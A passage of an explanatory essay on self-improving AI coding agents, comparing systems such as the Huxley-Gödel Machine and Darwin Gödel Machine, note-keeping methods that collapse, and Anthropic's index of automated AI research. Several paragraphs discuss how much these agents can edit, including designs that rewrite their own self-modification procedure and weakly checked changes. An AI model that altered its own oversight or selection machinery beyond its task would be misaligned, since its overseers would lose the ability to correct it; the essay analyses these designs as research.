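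To check this measure fairly, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own tests and the branch that contained its best descendant. When agents with more test results were given more weight, the measure's correlation with the best descendant's score was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Without that weighting, it was 0.51 on SWE-bench, only a little better than the other systems, and 0.87 on Polyglot. The measure also gives little information until an agent has descendants, so the system has to build on a poor base for a while before the measure can show that the base is poor.

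After 800 test attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7%), compared with 32 (53.3%) for the Darwin Gödel Machine's and 30 (50%) for SICA's. Differences this small could easily be chance, although the three systems finished in the same order on Polyglot. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a clearer advantage in computing time. It used 517 processor-hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, partly because its design lets processors work without waiting for each other.

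SICA never finished its SWE-bench run. After 360 test attempts, its requests repeatedly exceeded the amount of text the model could read at once, and it could no longer change itself. Wang and colleagues don't explain why the requests had grown so long. If SICA's own changes were responsible, this would be a rare example of a program that modified itself until it could no longer maintain itself.

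### Notes that lose information

Agents can also improve by writing notes for themselves about what has worked. *Agentic Context Engineering*, a 2025 paper by a different team (Zhang, Hu and colleagues), examined a method called Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model keeps a store of useful strategies and code. The team tested it on AppWorld, a set of tasks that use simulated applications such as email. After 60 steps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes as a 122-token summary, and its accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without any notes.

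This is a single example, but the paper argues that the same thing could happen with any method in which a language model rewrites all of its notes at every step. Information could also disappear gradually. If each rewrite kept 99% of the details, only about 55% would be left after 60 rewrites. The paper also describes a related problem, in which repeated attempts to improve a model's instructions make them short and generic. For example, instructions for writing software tests kept being reduced to little more than advice to check that the code behaves as expected.

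A summary tends to keep the general rule and drop the exceptions, which may have taken the most effort to discover. Spolsky feared that rewriting old programs would cause a similar loss.

To fix this, the team kept the notes as separate items and made only small changes to them. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or harmed. The model attempts a task, works out what it can learn from the result, and drafts a few new or corrected items. Ordinary code then merges these into the notes, so the model cannot rewrite the rest. Another step removes near-duplicates. On tests of agents, this method beat the alternatives by an average of 10.6%, and it reduced the time needed to update the notes.

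Small updates prevent a sudden collapse, but they could let outdated advice pile up, as it did in the large instruction file at OpenAI. Removing duplicates won't resolve contradictions between items. The counts should eventually expose bad advice, but only after it has misled the agent. They may also make a rule that matters once a year look useless. Keeping dated copies of the notes would be a simple extra protection. With them, the agent could have gone back to the 18,282-token version as soon as its accuracy fell.

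### Longer runs and stalled progress

Software rot can take years to appear, and these experiments involve comparatively few changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine creates a new agent only when the number of existing agents is no more than the number of test attempts raised to the power 0.6. That allows about 55 agents after 800 attempts and 220 after 8,000. Because the agents form a branching tree, even fewer changes separate the original agent from any one descendant.

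Wang and colleagues ran their system for 8,000 attempts, using all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The best agent solved 61.4%, up from 53.2% for the starting agent. The gain was about half that of the shorter run, despite ten times as many attempts, but the longer run began with a better agent and used different tasks. On 207 tasks from outside that set, the success rate rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so the improvement wasn't limited to the tests used to select the agent. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would have kept improving after 80 rounds.

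*Organon* (2026) describes stalls in an agent that searches for solutions to scientific and mathematical problems and revises its search method as it goes. The agent typically made its first revision after four attempts and put 11 into effect over a run. On one problem, spreading out points so that no three form a very small triangle, it went 35 attempts without a new record. Progress resumed after it changed how much computing time it gave to each extension of an earlier solution. On another problem, it was stuck for 41 attempts until it started showing its workers the code of the strongest rival solutions.

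These stalls don't look like rot. The agent was already close to its best results, where improvements are naturally rare, and its own revisions seem to have helped it start improving again. The revisions may not have been the cause, though, because an agent that keeps revising itself will often have made some revision shortly before a lucky attempt. Testing this would require running copies of the agent from the same point without the revision.

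### Why these agents may avoid rot

An archive lets a system abandon a branch whose code has become tangled and start again from an older agent. The lineage can therefore improve even though many individual agents fail, as with Hanson's generalist species. Going back loses little in the Darwin Gödel Machine because every agent faces the same benchmark. If the system returns to an agent from round 10, it loses only the improvements made since then, and it can look for others.

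The owners of a working program can't return to an earlier version so easily, because users depend on the features added since, and someone would have to add them again. A self-modifying system would face more of this difficulty if each round added tasks that all later agents had to keep solving. Researchers could also switch benchmarks halfway through a run and compare how quickly a highly evolved agent and the original agent adapt to the new benchmark.

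Another drawback of choosing between branches is that useful changes may end up in different agents. *The View from Nowhere* examines the gap between the tasks a population of agents can solve and the tasks its best member can solve. Its method looks for patterns across the population, then checks whether they explain the failures of the agent it is about to modify. Combining the strengths of several agents in one program may be harder, for the same reason that companies struggle to merge versions of a product that have drifted apart.

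The agents' programs are also small. To find an improvement, the Darwin Gödel Machine gives o1 the agent's entire code, which wouldn't be possible with the telephone switch. The language model does most of the difficult work, and changes to the agent's code can't damage the model. An agent also can't alter the procedure that selects parents and maintains the archive. The system can therefore always recover from a bad change, whereas a system that could edit everything might not.

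Some designs give up part of this protection. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and the newer Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) proposes trying several changes to the same parent and checking only that each child runs, keeps the interfaces it needs and stays within its permitted limits. These checks would catch fatal mistakes but could accept a change that makes the program harder to extend. But the system also keeps a record of earlier changes and the reasons for them, which could preserve some of the understanding that Naur thought programs lose.

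Choosing which versions to keep becomes more expensive as the tests do. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350. About 41 of the 80 new agents could edit code, so testing them would have cost over $14,000, or roughly two-thirds of the cost of the whole run. A larger system would need tests of many more functions, and those tests would still measure only what each version could do when tested.

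### When the successor is a new model

AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones, which is self-improvement on a much larger scale. Anthropic has started to track how much of its AI research and development is automated, using an index. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least collaborated, which means doing large parts of a task under close direction.

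Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that full autonomy would require an AI system to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic produced its figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The ratings could be biased because Anthropic's own models assessed how much its models contribute.

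This process differs from the Darwin Gödel Machine because it can replace the underlying model. If developers train the successor from scratch, it doesn't inherit any loss of plasticity from the old model. It can also have a new architecture, which would remove some early assumptions that further training could never remove. Hanson's argument about ageing minds then applies to each model only while it keeps learning, and the company can retire it before it becomes inflexible.

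The programs that prepare data, run training and test the results can remain in use from one model to the next, and they can rot like any other large codebase. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, so this software may be changing very quickly. Anthropic's index doesn't show whether those changes are getting harder to make, and better models could hide any added difficulty.
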